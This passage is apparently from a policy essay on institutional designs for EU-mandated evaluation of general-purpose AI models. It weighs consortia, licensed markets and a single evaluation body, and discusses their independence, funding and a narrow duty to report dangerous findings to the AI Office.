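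The consortium needs no new legislation and can bring together a laboratory, hacking specialists and AI researchers. It can be slow, as the long wait for the cyber contract showed. When the contract ends, the staff may leave with much of what they have learned. The Commission can't make them stay, but it could reduce this loss by requiring the consortium to hand over its tests and records.

A licensed market handles busy months best, because three simultaneous releases can go to three different firms. Evaluators could also try different methods, making it less likely that they all miss the same weakness. But a market with five to fifteen important clients will never resemble the one for financial audits. If the licensing body assigned evaluators to developers, as in Gujarat, it would remove the evaluators' main incentive to be lenient. Developers would reasonably want the right to object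 to a particular firm on security grounds.

### Two clients, one body

The 2027 capacity is supposed to help providers improve their models and help the AI Office supervise them. *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a looser version of this idea, in which the Commission's network might produce a shortlist of qualified reviewers whom both companies and the Commission could hire. With several names on the list, the Commission could re-examine a model by hiring someone other than the provider's evaluator, a choice it would not have with a single body.

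One practical advantage of a single body is that it could use the same staff and simulated networks to serve both providers and the Commission. Providers need evaluations at times the body can't control, while the Commission can often wait. A body with 18 evaluators, for example, could evaluate new releases in busy months and repeat evaluations for the Commission in quieter ones, at little extra cost. Two separate bodies would each need their own networks and reserve staff.

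The saving depends on keeping the two jobs separate. For any given model, the body should work for either the provider or the Commission, but not both. If the provider of Kestrel, the invented model used earlier, hired the body before release, the Commission would appoint someone else to evaluate it under Article 92. The body could still examine models like Heron that other evaluators had passed. The AI Office should also withhold its private tests from the staff who work for providers.

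Separate departments may not be enough to satisfy the rules on appointed experts, because both would belong to the legal entity that signs the contracts with providers. Two legal entities would appear more independent, but if they shared managers and staff, the Commission would have to ask whether the separation was real. It could accept the remaining ties to get experienced evaluators, provided that it published its reasons.

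A levy or a public budget should fund the body, rather than payments from individual providers, so that it receives the same amount whether or not Kestrel's provider likes its report. Providers might still have influence if they could take their models to another evaluator and make the body look unnecessary. Its budget should therefore depend on maintaining a certain capacity, not on how many providers choose it.

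The hardest question is what the body must tell the AI Office without the provider's permission. One workable rule would require it to report only specified dangers, such as a reliable way to bypass the safeguards of a model that the provider intends to release within days. The body would warn the provider and the Office at the same time, and would tell only the provider about ordinary weaknesses until the Model Report. The duty should be narrow because a provider that expects every early fault to reach the regulator will hide its unfinished models.

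To discourage providers from avoiding the body because of this duty, the AI Office could give full marks for independence only to evaluators that accept the same duty. Providers that chose an evaluator with no duty to warn the regulator would then have to explain the choice in their Model Reports. Scores can't bind providers outside the Code, so preventing all providers from avoiding the duty would take legislation.

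Each of the four forms could accommodate this arrangement, but with different compromises. An agency's founding law could include the duty to warn, but the agency would start work late. A licensed market would let the Commission readily choose a second evaluator, but each firm would want to keep its clients. A consortium could begin soonest, perhaps with a rule barring its partners from selling other services to the providers they examine. Capgemini, Wavestone or a similar consultancy might then decide that the evaluation work was worth less than the business it would have to give up. A public institute would have no such business to lose, which makes a group of existing public laboratories, such as France's LNE and INESIA, a plausible core for 2027. The laboratories would still need to hire elicitation specialists, and they, or the Commission on their behalf, would need to persuade developers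 to provide the models.
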